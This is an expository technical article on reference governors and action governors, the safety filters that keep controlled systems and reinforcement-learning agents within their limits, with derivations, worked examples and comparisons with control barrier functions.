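# Reference governors and action governors as safety filters for reinforcement learning

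## How does a reference governor keep a system within its limits?

A reference governor is an add-on algorithm that sits between the source of commands (a pilot, a driver, or a planning program) and an automatic control system. It passes each command through unchanged unless following it would push the system past one of its limits, in which case it substitutes a milder command. Control engineers have studied reference governors since the late 1980s. Reference governors are one type of safety filter, a module that checks a proposed command or action and changes it only when it would risk breaking a limit.

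The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as a car. Its *state* is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes it at one moment, and the *action* is the input that moves it, such as the throttle angle. A *feedback controller* measures the state many times a second and computes the next action to bring some quantity to a target value, called the *reference* (also the command or set-point). In cruise control, the reference is the speed the driver has chosen. The plant and controller together form the *closed-loop system*. *Disturbances* are unknown influences, such as hills and headwinds, that designers assume stay within a known bounded set. A *constraint* is a limit on the state or action that must hold at every time step, such as a motor's maximum torque or a battery's maximum temperature.

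Many controllers are linear, meaning that doubling the distance to the target doubles the action. A controller that responds quickly to small commands will therefore act far too strongly on a large one. Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano (2014), in *Reference and Command Governors*, simulated a force pushing a mass along a line, with limits of 0.1 on both speed and force. Small position commands didn't break the limits, but a command to move by 0.5 produced a force of about 0.46 and a speed of about 0.2.

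In a real machine the actuator cannot deliver such a force, and the result can be worse than a slow response. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, describe how a controller that accumulates past error keeps doing so while the actuator is at its limit, and then overshoots badly. If the plant is unstable without control, a large enough command can make the whole loop unstable.

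To keep a system within its limits, designers can detune the controller, but this makes it sluggish for every command, including those that would not violate the limits. They can replace it with model predictive control, which at each step computes the best sequence of future actions under the constraints. Or they can keep the controller and add a governor. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016) explain in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* that practitioners may prefer a governor because they want to preserve an existing controller, or because they worry about the computing, tuning and certification that a new one would need.

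Reinforcement learning makes it harder to keep a system within its limits. A program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It observes the state, picks an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. To discover better actions, the agent has to try some whose outcome it does not yet know. This is called *exploration*, and it often means adding random noise to the action chosen by the policy. An agent learning to follow another car will sooner or later accelerate when it should brake. A penalty in the reward can discourage the mistake, but the agent usually has to make it first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) addresses this by placing a filter derived from the reference governor between the agent and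 the plant.

### Safe pairs of state and reference

The classical theory starts from a linear model of the closed-loop system in discrete time:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t),  y(t) = Cx(t) + Dv(t).

Here x is the state, v is the reference that the system receives, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. The vector y contains every quantity that has a limit, and y(t) must lie in a given set Y at every step. Because the model already contains the controller, y can include the action as well as the state. The user's desired reference is r, which may differ from v.

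Future commands are unknown, so the governor answers a simpler question: what would happen if v stayed constant from now on? For a linear model the answer is a formula. After k steps the limited quantities would be

ŷ(k) = CAᵏx + C(I − A)⁻¹(I − Aᵏ)Bv + Dv.

The *maximal output admissible set*, written O∞, contains every pair (v, x) for which ŷ(k) lies in Y for every integer k ≥ 0. Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan introduced it in 1991. A candidate reference is safe to apply if it forms such a pair with the current state.

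The limits must hold at every future step k, and each step adds its own inequalities. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) notes that an exact description of O∞ requires infinitely many of them. The problem comes from references whose resting point lies exactly on a limit. A system that oscillates as it settles will then cross the limit repeatedly, by ever smaller amounts, and no finite number of checks rules out the next small violation.

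The remedy is to use a slightly smaller set, Õ∞, which allows only references whose steady output lies in (1 − ε)Y, that is, inside the limits by a small margin ε. A stable system's oscillations die out, so after some number of steps k* they are smaller than the margin, and every later inequality holds automatically. For one k* to work for all pairs, A must be stable (all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle), Y must be closed and bounded, and it must be possible to determine the whole state from y over time. To find k*, the designer adds the inequalities for one more step at a time and stops when the new ones exclude nothing. With linear limits, each test is a linear program, solved before the system runs. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but a smaller ε usually requires more inequalities.

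Õ∞ is also *positively invariant*, meaning that a pair (v, x) that starts in the set never leaves it while v is held constant. If the predictions from the current state satisfy the limits at every step, so do the predictions from the next state, because they are the same list without its first entry. The margin condition also still holds, because it depends only on v, which has not changed.

### The scalar governor

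The simplest design, the scalar reference governor, moves the applied reference some fraction of the way from its last value to the desired one:

v(t) = v(t−1) + κ(t)(r(t) − v(t−1)).

At each step the governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (v(t), x(t)) lies in Õ∞. It passes on the user's reference unchanged when κ = 1 and repeats its own previous reference when κ = 0.

The guarantee depends on the governor always being able to repeat the previous reference. At the last step, the governor chose v(t−1) so that the pair (v(t−1), x(t−1)) was in Õ∞. Because Õ∞ is positively invariant, (v(t−1), x(t)) is in Õ∞ too. So if the governor's problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. The designer only has to supply a safe reference at start-up, and starting the system at rest at an admissible set-point is enough to ensure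 one exists.

For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where x is a position and u the action, with the controller u = 0.5(v − x) and the limit |u| ≤ 0.2. The system starts at x = 0 with v = 0, and the user asks for r = 1. With v constant, the gap v − x halves at every step, and so does the action. The first action is therefore the largest, so only k = 0 needs checking, and the safe pairs are those with |v − x| ≤ 0.4. The margin ε changes nothing here, because the action at rest is zero for every v. As v rises toward r, the largest admissible fraction is κ = (0.4 + x − v(t−1)) / (r − v(t−1)), or 1 if that is smaller.

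| Step | Position x | κ | Governed reference v | Action with governor | Action without governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.031 |

Without the governor, the action exceeds the limit at the first two steps. The governor holds the action exactly at the limit for four steps, after which the original controller acts alone again. Detuning the controller instead makes the response slower. The controller u = 0.2(v − x) is weak enough to respect the limit on its own for this target, but it brings x only to 0.59 by step 4, compared with 0.8 with the governor.

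The method is the same for larger systems, but with more inequalities. The moving-mass example from Kolmanovsky and colleagues needed 36. Each inequality gives an upper bound on κ after one division, and the governor uses the smallest bound, so the computation at each step is short and always the same length.

In the example, v reached r at step 3 and stayed there. In general, if r stays constant from some time on and is admissible with the margin ε, v becomes exactly equal to r after finitely many steps. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (Garone and Kolmanovsky, 2021) gives the reasoning for a close relative of the scalar governor. The distance from v to r never grows, and the changes in v must shrink towards zero. As v slows down, the state approaches the resting point that belongs to v. Near that point, the margin leaves room for v to move further by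 at least some fixed amount, so v reaches r after a finite number of such moves.

If r is itself inadmissible, v stops at the last admissible point on the straight line towards it.

### Several references at once

A scalar κ works poorly when a system has more than one reference. Suppose an autopilot takes both a speed and an altitude reference, and only the altitude change is near a limit. The governor scales both changes by the same fraction, so limiting the altitude change also delays the speed change.

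The *command governor* removes this coupling. At each step it chooses the whole reference vector v anew to minimize (v − r)ᵀQ(v − r), a weighted squared distance to the desired reference, over all v for which (v, x(t)) lies in Õ∞. The matrix Q sets how much a deviation in each component matters. With linear limits, this is a quadratic program with few variables but often many inequalities, and solving it at every step usually takes an iterative algorithm instead of a few divisions.

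If a sudden disturbance moves the state to where the old reference is unsafe, the command governor can search for any safe reference, while the scalar governor can search only the line between v(t−1) and r. At start-up, a safe reference must exist, but the command governor doesn't need to know it in advance. Garone and Kolmanovsky have reservations about this flexibility because the reference may jump erratically, and in some applications holding the old value briefly is preferable.

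Designers can also let the planned reference vary over the prediction. The *extended command governor* adds a term that decays over time to the constant reference, which enlarges the set of states from which the system can recover. With one choice of this term, it coincides with a form of model predictive control. Garone and colleagues treat governors in general as a special kind of predictive controller that manipulates references and usually plans a single move.

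### Bounded disturbances

The predictions so far assumed that no unknown disturbance acts on the system. To account for one, we add a term B_w w(t) to the model, where w can take any value in a bounded set W. The output after k steps is then the old prediction ŷ(k) plus some element of a set Ŷₖ, which contains every displacement that k steps of disturbance could have caused.

The governor must keep the entire cloud inside Y. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky (1999), in *Fast Reference Governors for Systems with State and Control Constraints*, did this with an operation known as the Pontryagin difference:

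Y ~ Ŷₖ = all points z such that z + d lies in Y for every d in Ŷₖ.

Requiring ŷ(k) to lie in Y ~ Ŷₖ for every k gives the maximal output admissible set for the disturbed system. If Y has flat faces, subtracting Ŷₖ moves each face inward by the most that the disturbance can shift the output in that direction. Because the closed loop is stable, the effects of past disturbances fade and the sets Ŷₖ grow towards a finite limit. The tightened set can still be described in finitely many steps and is still positively invariant, now for every disturbance sequence in W, so κ = 0 remains feasible.

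Allowing for disturbances makes the governor more cautious. Suppose the worked example has a position limit x ≤ 1 and a disturbance of at most 0.02 per step. The effect of each disturbance halves at every later step, so together they can displace x by at most 0.02 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.04. The governor will then never issue a reference above 0.96, so the target of 1 is out of reach even when there is no disturbance. If W is large enough, nothing satisfies the tightened limits and no reference is safe. Gilbert and Kolmanovsky acknowledge that modeling a disturbance only by its bounds leads to more cautious designs than modeling it statistically. Designs based on bounds do, however, protect against the worst case.

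The disturbance w can also account for errors in the model. An adaptive cruise controller may use a model in which the car ahead keeps a constant speed, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* treats that car's real acceleration as w. The guarantee then holds only while the real acceleration stays within the bounds the designer specified.

### Nonlinear systems

The future states of a nonlinear closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), v(t)) generally have no closed-form formula, so Alberto Bemporad's 1998 governor simulates them. For each candidate κ, it runs the model forward with v constant, checks the constraints up to a horizon k*, and requires the resting point to satisfy them with a margin. Since κ is still the only unknown, bisection or a grid search is enough to choose it, but each trial requires a simulation, and the designer has to find a sufficiently long k*.

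A *Lyapunov function* V(x, v) can replace the simulation. It works like a measure of energy that is zero at the resting point for v and never increases while v stays constant. The designer computes a level Γ(v) such that every state with V(x, v) ≤ Γ(v) satisfies the constraints. A state in this set stays in it while v is constant, so the governor only needs to check this one inequality. The set rarely covers the whole safe region, so the governed reference tends to move more slowly than it could.

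Marco Nicotra and Emanuele Garone turned this idea into a governor with no search at all in *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014). Their *explicit reference governor* works in continuous time and prescribes the speed at which the reference moves. In a common form,

dv/dt = c (Γ(v) − V(x, v)) (r − v) / max(‖r − v‖, ε),

where c and ε are positive constants. The last factor points the reference towards the target. The difference Γ(v) − V(x, v) sets the pace: it is large when the state sits deep in the bowl and zero at the rim. If the state reaches the rim, the reference stops, the energy V falls while the reference waits, and the motion resumes.

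Later work separates the two factors and writes dv/dt = Δ(x, v)ρ(v, r). *Spacecraft Attitude Control with Nonconvex Constraints* (2019) interprets Δ, the *dynamic safety margin*, as the distance between the constraint boundary and the path the system would follow if v were held constant. The *navigation field* ρ gives the direction in which to move the reference, around an obstacle if necessary, so that its resting points remain admissible. *Control Barrier Function for Linearizable Systems with High Relative Degrees* (Liang, Cai and Vasile, 2023) proves that Δ cannot become negative. It would first have to pass through zero, but at zero the reference stops moving, and by definition Δ cannot fall below zero while the reference is constant.

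The hard part is finding a good Δ for a particular system. Explicit governors need little computation, but they are generally more cautious than governors that optimize. Work on this approach continues, and *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) likewise treats the reference's velocity as the quantity to design.

### From fighter aircraft to engine controllers

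The first governors were continuous-time schemes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (March 1988), Kapasouris, Athans and Stein added a supervisory loop to a linear controller that intervened only for large signals. Their July report on unstable plants introduced the name "Reference Governor" for a filter on the command, and demonstrated it in a simulation of the AFTI-16 experimental fighter. The filtered reference followed the pilot's command at the fastest rate that would not saturate the controls. Kapasouris and colleagues acknowledged that this rate was difficult to compute and required measurements of the plant's full state, and that some disturbance could always cause saturation. To handle disturbances, they reserved part of the actuator's range, a forerunner of the later set subtraction.

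Working in discrete time made the computation practical. On an aircraft problem from the earlier work, Gilbert and Tan's admissible sets cut computing times by several orders of magnitude. In 1994, Gilbert, Ilya Kolmanovsky and Tan built a discrete-time reference governor on these sets. A first version scaled the command, v = κr, and could oscillate; the incremental rule with v(t−1) replaced it. During the same years, Bemporad and Edoardo Mosca developed command governors from predictive control. In 1999, Gilbert and Kolmanovsky extended the method to handle disturbances. They also showed that simpler subsets of Õ∞ suffice, even if they are not invariant, because the governor holds the old reference when no κ passes the test. *Automatica* published a survey of the field by Garone and colleagues in 2017.

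According to the survey, reference governors have been most successful where dynamics are fast, computing power is limited and the system has to operate close to its limits. On turbocharged petrol engines, for example, governors moderate the throttle and air-charge commands to prevent surge, a breakdown of the flow through the compressor, and engineers have tested them in a vehicle. Another governor protects a fuel cell from oxygen starvation; on a production microcontroller it needed 1.3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle and 4 kilobytes of memory. In precision manufacturing the tool must follow a fixed pattern, so the governor leaves the path unchanged and sets how many points of the pattern the machine processes in the next period. The survey also lists electromagnetic actuators, gas turbines, spacecraft, and voltage and frequency regulation in power grids. Much of its aerospace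 evidence comes from simulation, although one group tested governors on radio-controlled helicopters.

### What the governor takes for granted

A reference governor needs a closed loop that already settles when the reference is held constant, because the governor does not stabilize the system itself. Every step of the theory requires this, including the finite horizon k*, the finite tightening for disturbances and the convergence of v to r. Recent designs make the same assumption. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) starts from a loop that an inner controller has already stabilized, and so does *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026), which works from recorded data.

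The controller must also stay the same, because its gains are part of the matrices A and B from which the designer computed the set. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a controller that adapts while it operates, which means κ = 0 is no longer a dependable fallback. A reinforcement learning agent would be even harder to accommodate, since each training update changes the policy and therefore the closed loop that the set describes. Garone and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which the governor comes after the controller and corrects the signals sent to the actuators. Engineers could then redesign the controller without redesigning the governor.

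## How does an action governor choose a safe action, and what does it guarantee?

An action governor sits between the plant and the controller or learning agent, and corrects actions instead of references. *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints* (Li, Han et al., 2020) introduced the scheme. The governor uses a model of only the plant, so the controller can change or learn.

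At every time step the governor receives the measured state x and the *proposed action* uₚ, and solves this problem:

minimize ‖u − uₚ‖² over all admissible actions u, such that f(x, u, w) lies in S for every w in W.

Here f is the model that gives the next state, W is the set of possible disturbances and S is the *safe set*. If uₚ meets the condition, the governor applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest action that does. The designer can weight the components of the action so that, for example, a change in steering counts more than a change in throttle.

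The governor checks only one step ahead, so S has to account for all later steps. It contains the states from which admissible actions can keep all constraints satisfied for all time, whatever the disturbance. A state that satisfies the constraints now can still be outside S. Suppose a car that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² must stay at least 2 m behind another car driving at constant speed. At a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, it satisfies the constraint. But it needs 4 m to lose that closing speed, so the gap will shrink to 1 m even under full braking. At this closing speed, the governor has to start full braking by the time the gap is 6 m.

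### Computing the safe set

The computation works backward from the constraints. Let S₀ be the set of all states that satisfy them, and define

Sₖ₊₁ = all x in Sₖ for which some admissible u puts f(x, u, w) in Sₖ for every w in W.

From a state in Sₖ, the right actions can keep the system within its constraints for at least k more steps. Each action may depend on the state reached so far, so the disturbance does not have to be known in advance. Each round of the recursion can only remove states, and S is the set that remains after infinitely many rounds. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) studied when this recursion converges, long before action governors existed.

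Take the one-dimensional system

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.2 and |x| ≤ 1.

Without control, x doubles at every step. Suppose Sₖ is the interval |x| ≤ sₖ. To leave room for the disturbance, the action must achieve |2x + u| ≤ sₖ − 0.2. Since u can correct by at most 1, this is possible when 2|x| ≤ sₖ + 0.8. Hence sₖ₊₁ = (sₖ + 0.8)/2, and starting from s₀ = 1 this gives

sₖ = 0.8 + 0.2/2ᵏ.

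The limit is x = 0.8. There, the strongest correction and the worst disturbance give a next state of 1.6 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the system can only just stay at the limit.

Now suppose x = 0.5 and the agent proposes u = 0.4, which would make the next state 1.4 before any disturbance. The governor requires |1 + u| ≤ 0.6, which leaves the actions from −1 to −0.4. It applies −0.4, the closest of these to the proposal, and the next state then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the disturbance.

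In 2020, Li and colleagues found the safe set by computing its complement. They started from an exclusion zone X₀, such as an obstacle, and added the states from which every admissible action leads into the zone. Repeating this step gives a growing sequence of *unrecoverable sets* Xₖ, and the safe set is everything outside all of them. A state is outside Xₖ exactly when some sequence of actions avoids the zone for k steps, so both constructions give the same safe set. Computing the complement is convenient for an obstacle because the zone is a simple shape, whereas the free space around it is unbounded.

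### Obstacles and uncertain models

The free space around an obstacle is also *non-convex*, meaning that a straight line between two free points may run through the obstacle. A convex set with flat faces can be described by a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, so with a linear model the governor solves a quadratic program, as the command governor does. But a point is outside a box if it is beyond at least one of the faces, and a list of linear inequalities that must all hold can't express that condition, so the governor has to solve a different kind of problem.

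The usual remedy is to give each face i a variable δᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and to require

Gᵢ(Ax + Bu) ≥ gᵢ − M(1 − δᵢ),

where Gᵢ and gᵢ describe the face and M is a very large number. If δᵢ = 1, the next state must lie beyond face i. If δᵢ = 0, the inequality holds automatically. Requiring the δᵢ to sum to 1 makes the solver pick one face. The squared distance together with these yes-or-no variables makes a *mixed-integer quadratic program*, which can take much longer to solve because the solver may have to compare many combinations.

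In a 2020 simulation of a robot passing a diamond-shaped obstacle, Li and colleagues used bisection instead of solving this program. They assumed a known safe action that pushes the robot away from the obstacle, and searched along the line between it and the proposed action. The robot reached its target without a collision. Such a search always returns a safe action, but a safe action closer to the proposal may lie off the line.

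The first action governor did not account for disturbances. The 2021 work on safe reinforcement learning for car following accounted for bounded ones. *Robust Action Governor for Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems With Additive Disturbances* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) handled them in *piecewise affine models*, which follow a different linear rule, with a constant offset, in each region of the state space. One example is a spring that is stiffer near its center than at its ends. The governor has access to the current state, so it can determine which rule applies.

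*Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method to uncertain parameters. If the mass of a load is unknown, the error in the predicted motion grows with the force applied, so a fixed disturbance bound large enough for the greatest force would be too cautious for small ones. Li, Li and colleagues instead describe the true model as an unknown weighted average of several known models. For a mass between 0.5 and 1.5 kg, two models are enough, one for each extreme. If an action leads into a convex set under each of the known models, it also does so under every weighted average of them, so the governor only needs to check the known models.

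For this check to work with a non-convex safe set, Li and colleagues divide the set into convex pieces and require all possible next states to fall into the same piece. As a result, the governor rejects some safe actions, such as one whose possible next states all lie in the safe set but are spread across two adjoining pieces.

The design was tested in a simulated soft landing, where a force of up to 10 N pulls a mass on a spring towards a wall. The mass may touch the wall at no more than 0.5 m/s, and an unknown force of up to 1 N disturbs it. Without the governor, a learned policy broke the limits. With the governor, it broke none, either in a single run where the disturbance always pushed in the direction of motion or in 500 runs with random disturbances and masses. The single run is the harder test, because random disturbances rarely push the same way for long.

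### What the guarantees require

An action governor keeps the system safe through constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility. Constraint satisfaction holds because any solution of the governor's problem puts the next state in S, and every state in S satisfies the constraints. Recursive feasibility holds because every state in S has an admissible action that keeps the next state in S whatever the disturbance. So if the system starts in S, the governor will always find a safe action, however the agent chooses its proposals, even at random.

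The proof assumes that the system starts in S, that the state measurement is exact, and that the disturbances and parameters stay within their bounds. In the example, suppose x is 0.55 but the sensor reads 0.5. The governor again applies −0.4, and the next state can reach 0.9. A disturbance of 0.3 at x = 0.8 also takes the next state to 0.9. There the constraint |x| ≤ 1 still holds, but the governor's problem no longer has a solution, and two further disturbances of 0.2 would push x to 1.2 even under full correction.

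A more technical assumption is needed to go from finite k to infinity. A state that lies in every Sₖ has an action that works for 10 steps, one that works for 100 and so on, but these may all be different actions. A machine might, for example, choose any whole number n as its first action, then stay within its limits for n steps before breaking them. Some n is large enough for every k, but no n keeps the machine within its limits forever. Bertsekas constructed a one-dimensional system with this defect. Its sets Sₖ shrink to a nonempty limit, but the system cannot stay in the allowed region forever from any state in that limit.

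Bertsekas also proved a condition that rules this out. A single action works for all time if, for all sufficiently large k, the set of state-action pairs that keep the next state in Sₖ is nonempty and *compact* (closed and bounded, in ordinary Euclidean space). Li and colleagues adopted this condition in 2022. It holds, for example, if the model is continuous, disturbances are additive, and the allowed states, actions and disturbances each form a compact set. Piecewise affine models must be checked more carefully, because their predictions can jump at the border between two regions.

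The 2020 proof needs a similar condition, although Li and colleagues state its key lemma for arbitrary sets of actions. The lemma holds when the exclusion zone is open and the set of actions is compact, as in both of their examples, but it can fail if actions are unbounded.

### Stopping the recursion early

A computer can carry out only finitely many rounds of the recursion, so the 2022 design replaces S with Sₖ for a large k (k = 60 in the soft-landing simulation). Unless the recursion has converged, Sₖ contains all of S plus states from which the system can satisfy its constraints for k steps but not forever.

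In the one-dimensional example, S₃ is the interval |x| ≤ 0.825. If the state starts at x = 0.82 and the disturbance stays at 0.2, applying the strongest correction, u = −1, at every step moves the state to 0.84, 0.88, 0.96 and then 1.12, which breaks the constraint at the fourth step. No other admissible actions would have done better. A governor that uses S₃ in place of S fails at the first step. Its problem has no solution because keeping the next state within 0.825 would require an action of −1.015, which is not admissible. S₃ is defined only so that some action can keep the next state in S₂, which is larger than S₃.

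How much this matters depends on how fast the recursion converges. After 60 rounds, the interval in the example is too wide by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, far less than a computer's rounding error. But if deviations grew by 1 percent per step instead of doubling, and the actuator were weak enough to keep the limit at 0.8, more than half of the original excess would remain after 60 rounds.

If a round removes nothing, the recursion has converged and the guarantee is exact. Li and colleagues also proved in 2020 that a finite k is enough if the system can never reach the states that later rounds would remove. But to check this, the designer has to know something about the limit, and stopping early was meant to avoid that.

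*Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) points out that the truncated sets are not very useful for designing controllers, because the system cannot always stay in them. It instead runs the recursion on a slightly modified system, which gives sets the system can stay in after finitely many rounds of the recursion. In the example, the designer could run it as if the disturbance could reach 0.21. Five rounds then give |x| ≤ 0.797, and the system can stay in this interval forever under the real bound of 0.2.

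Another way is to start from a small set that is already safe and enlarge it. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes a version that starts from the origin, for systems without disturbances. With the disturbance in the example, the method can start from the interval |x| ≤ 0.2, because the action u = −2x always returns the system to it. Each round adds the states from which some action leads into the previous interval.

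| Rounds | Shrinking from outside: \|x\| at most | Growing from inside: \|x\| at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.7625 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Every interval in the right-hand column is safe, so the designer can stop after any round, though stopping early makes the governor more cautious.

### The generalized action governor

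The *generalized action governor*, in its revised version of early 2026, derives its safe set from a *backup policy* supplied by the designer, a controller π₀(x, v) that brings the system to rest, or close to it, when the reference v stays constant. The safe set Π contains pairs of state x and reference v, and it must be *returnable*. This means that from any pair in Π, the backup policy may take the system out of the set temporarily, but it always returns the system to Π and violates no constraint in the meantime. A positively invariant set, which the system never leaves, is a special case.

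At each step, the governor considers the actions that lead to a state belonging to some pair in Π for every disturbance, and chooses the one closest to the proposed action. If no such action exists, it applies the backup policy with the reference held constant until one does. This fallback lets the designer use sets that are easy to store or compute but are not positively invariant.

For a linear system, the designer can build the safe set from the maximal output admissible set of the closed loop formed by the plant and the backup policy. A state is in the safe set if at least one constant reference is safe for it. This set is far easier to compute than the one defined by the recursion above. If the constraints are convex, so is the set, and the governor needs no binary variables. Recursive feasibility is also easy to prove because the backup action is always a candidate.

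The drawback is that the set depends on the backup policy. In the one-dimensional example, the policy u = −1.5x + 0.5v gives the full interval |x| ≤ 0.8, apart from the small margin ε. The weaker policy u = −1.2x + 0.2v also stabilizes the system, but it corrects so slowly that disturbances can add up to a displacement of 1. Countering that would take an action of 1.2, which exceeds the limit, so the set of safe pairs is empty.

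When the system has finitely many states, actions, references and disturbances, an algorithm can build Π by checking pairs one at a time. It starts from a set of pairs known to be safe and positively invariant, such as resting points that satisfy the constraints. It adds a pair if the pair satisfies the constraints and the backup policy leads from it into the set under every disturbance. It rejects a pair if the pair violates a constraint or if some disturbance leads from it to a rejected pair. The backup policy leads safely from every accepted pair back to the starting set, so the designer can stop the algorithm at any time and use the pairs accepted so far.

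The algorithm can also handle a continuous system if the designer approximates it on a grid. In the developers' example, which has two state variables, position and speed, each with a grid spacing of 0.5, the resulting set closely matched the one from the linear method. But the grid model rounds each predicted state to the nearest grid point, which can shift each variable by up to 0.25. The guarantee therefore applies to the grid model, and extends to the real system only if the disturbance bound also covers this rounding. Adding a third state variable with 100 grid points would also multiply the number of pairs of state and reference by 100, and the example already has about 520,000.

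### Comparison with reference governors and control barrier functions

An action governor can choose any admissible action, whereas a reference governor can choose only actions that its controller would produce for some reference, which it assumes will stay constant. In 2020, Li and colleagues compared the two in a simulated car that started 18 m behind another, closing at 4 m/s, and had to settle 2.5 m behind it. Both governors respected the minimum gap of 2 m and the acceleration limits, but the action governor allowed the car into a strictly larger set of states, and the car settled faster.

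This advantage shrinks if the designer takes the safe set from a backup policy. The linear version of the generalized governor then uses the same set of states as a reference governor built around that policy, although within that set it can still choose any admissible action. Reference governors can also handle some non-convex constraints. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) presents one for allowed regions made up of several convex sets.

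A *control barrier function* is another basis for filters that correct actions. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal for which

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t)),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This limits how fast the system can approach the edge. With h(x) = 0.8 − |x| and γ = 1, the filter treats the one-dimensional example exactly as the action governor does. With γ = 0.5 it would change the proposed 0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.55 instead of −0.4, and so keep the system further from the edge.

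It is hard to find a function h for which an admissible action always exists. In the example, h(x) = 1 − |x|, taken directly from the constraint, does not work. At x = 0.95, even with γ = 1, it requires an action of −1.1, which the actuator cannot deliver. The designer has to account for the action limits when choosing h, just as the safe-set recursion does.

The generalized governor paper compares the action governor with a barrier-function filter in simulation, using the same system as for the grid. Position, speed and action were all limited. From the one starting state tested, the controller alone broke the constraints and both filters satisfied them, so the simulation does not show that either filter is safer than the other. The paper's argument for the action governor is theoretical: it has a proof of recursive feasibility under simultaneous limits on state and action, whereas the barrier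 method used in the comparison has none, and its optimization problem may become unsolvable once the action is limited.

Researchers have also begun to build barrier functions from reference governor theory. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) builds them from the safety margin of the explicit reference governor, and *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the idea to uncertain systems.

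## What happens when an agent learns behind a governor?

Work that combines sets from reference governor theory with reinforcement learning goes back to at least 2018, when Zhaojian Li, Kalabić and Chu published *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to save fuel in adaptive cruise control while a supervisor screened its exploratory actions using a constraint-admissible set, a relative of the maximal output admissible set. The agent received a penalty for each correction. It gradually learned the constraints, and the supervisor intervened less and less.

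### Supervised learning on a car suspension

*Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chu and Kalabić, 2019) applied a less cautious version of this design to a simulated active suspension, in which an actuator pushes between the car's body and its wheel. The model covers one wheel and a quarter of the body, and has four state variables. The constraints limited the actuator's force, the body's vertical acceleration, the suspension's travel and the tire's deflection. A conventional linear controller already stabilized the system, and the agent learned an adjustment to the controller's output to make the ride smoother.

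For each proposed adjustment, the supervisor solves a linear program to find a sequence of later adjustments that satisfies the constraints and brings the system, within a fixed number of steps, to a state from which the conventional controller is safe on its own. If such a sequence exists, the supervisor lets the proposal through, and the agent's reward falls in proportion to the smallest total effort such a sequence would take. If none exists, the supervisor picks a safe adjustment at random. This gives the agent more varied experience than an action governor would, because an action governor picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which usually lies at the edge of the safe range.

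When the governor corrects a proposal, the agent stores two experiences. One pairs the safe adjustment with the reward it earned. The other is virtual and pairs the unsafe proposal with a penalty of 100, although the system never carried out that proposal. Li, Chu and Kalabić added the virtual experience because an agent that sees only the results of safe actions has no data to teach it that unsafe actions are bad.

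The supervisor's guarantee is weaker than an action governor's. The supervisor treats part of the road's unevenness as random noise, so it satisfies the constraints only with a chosen probability. It also assumes that sudden jumps, such as potholes, are rare enough for the effect of one to fade before the next.

Li, Chu and Kalabić trained two agents for 100 episodes each. The first explored a wide range of adjustments. The second explored a range half as wide, was penalized more for effort and received a signal when the road had just jumped. They also tested a combination that used the first agent on ordinary road and the second after a jump. The learned policies ran without the supervisor in 500 test episodes.

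| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with wide exploration | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Agent with narrow exploration | 0.0% | −24.01 |
| Combination of the two | 0.0% | −23.14 |
| Conventional controller | 1.8% | −23.61 |

The return is the total reward in an episode, averaged here over the episodes without a violation. Values closer to zero are better. The agent that improved the ride most broke the constraints about as often as the conventional controller, so it had not learned them well enough to do without supervision. The combination never broke them, but its return was only 2 percent better than the conventional controller's. Zero violations in 500 episodes is still statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Li, Chu and Kalabić left tests on a physical suspension to future work.

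### Q-learning with an action governor

The suspension agent adjusted a loop that a fixed controller had already stabilized. An action governor doesn't need a stabilized loop, so the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* could learn the low-level control.

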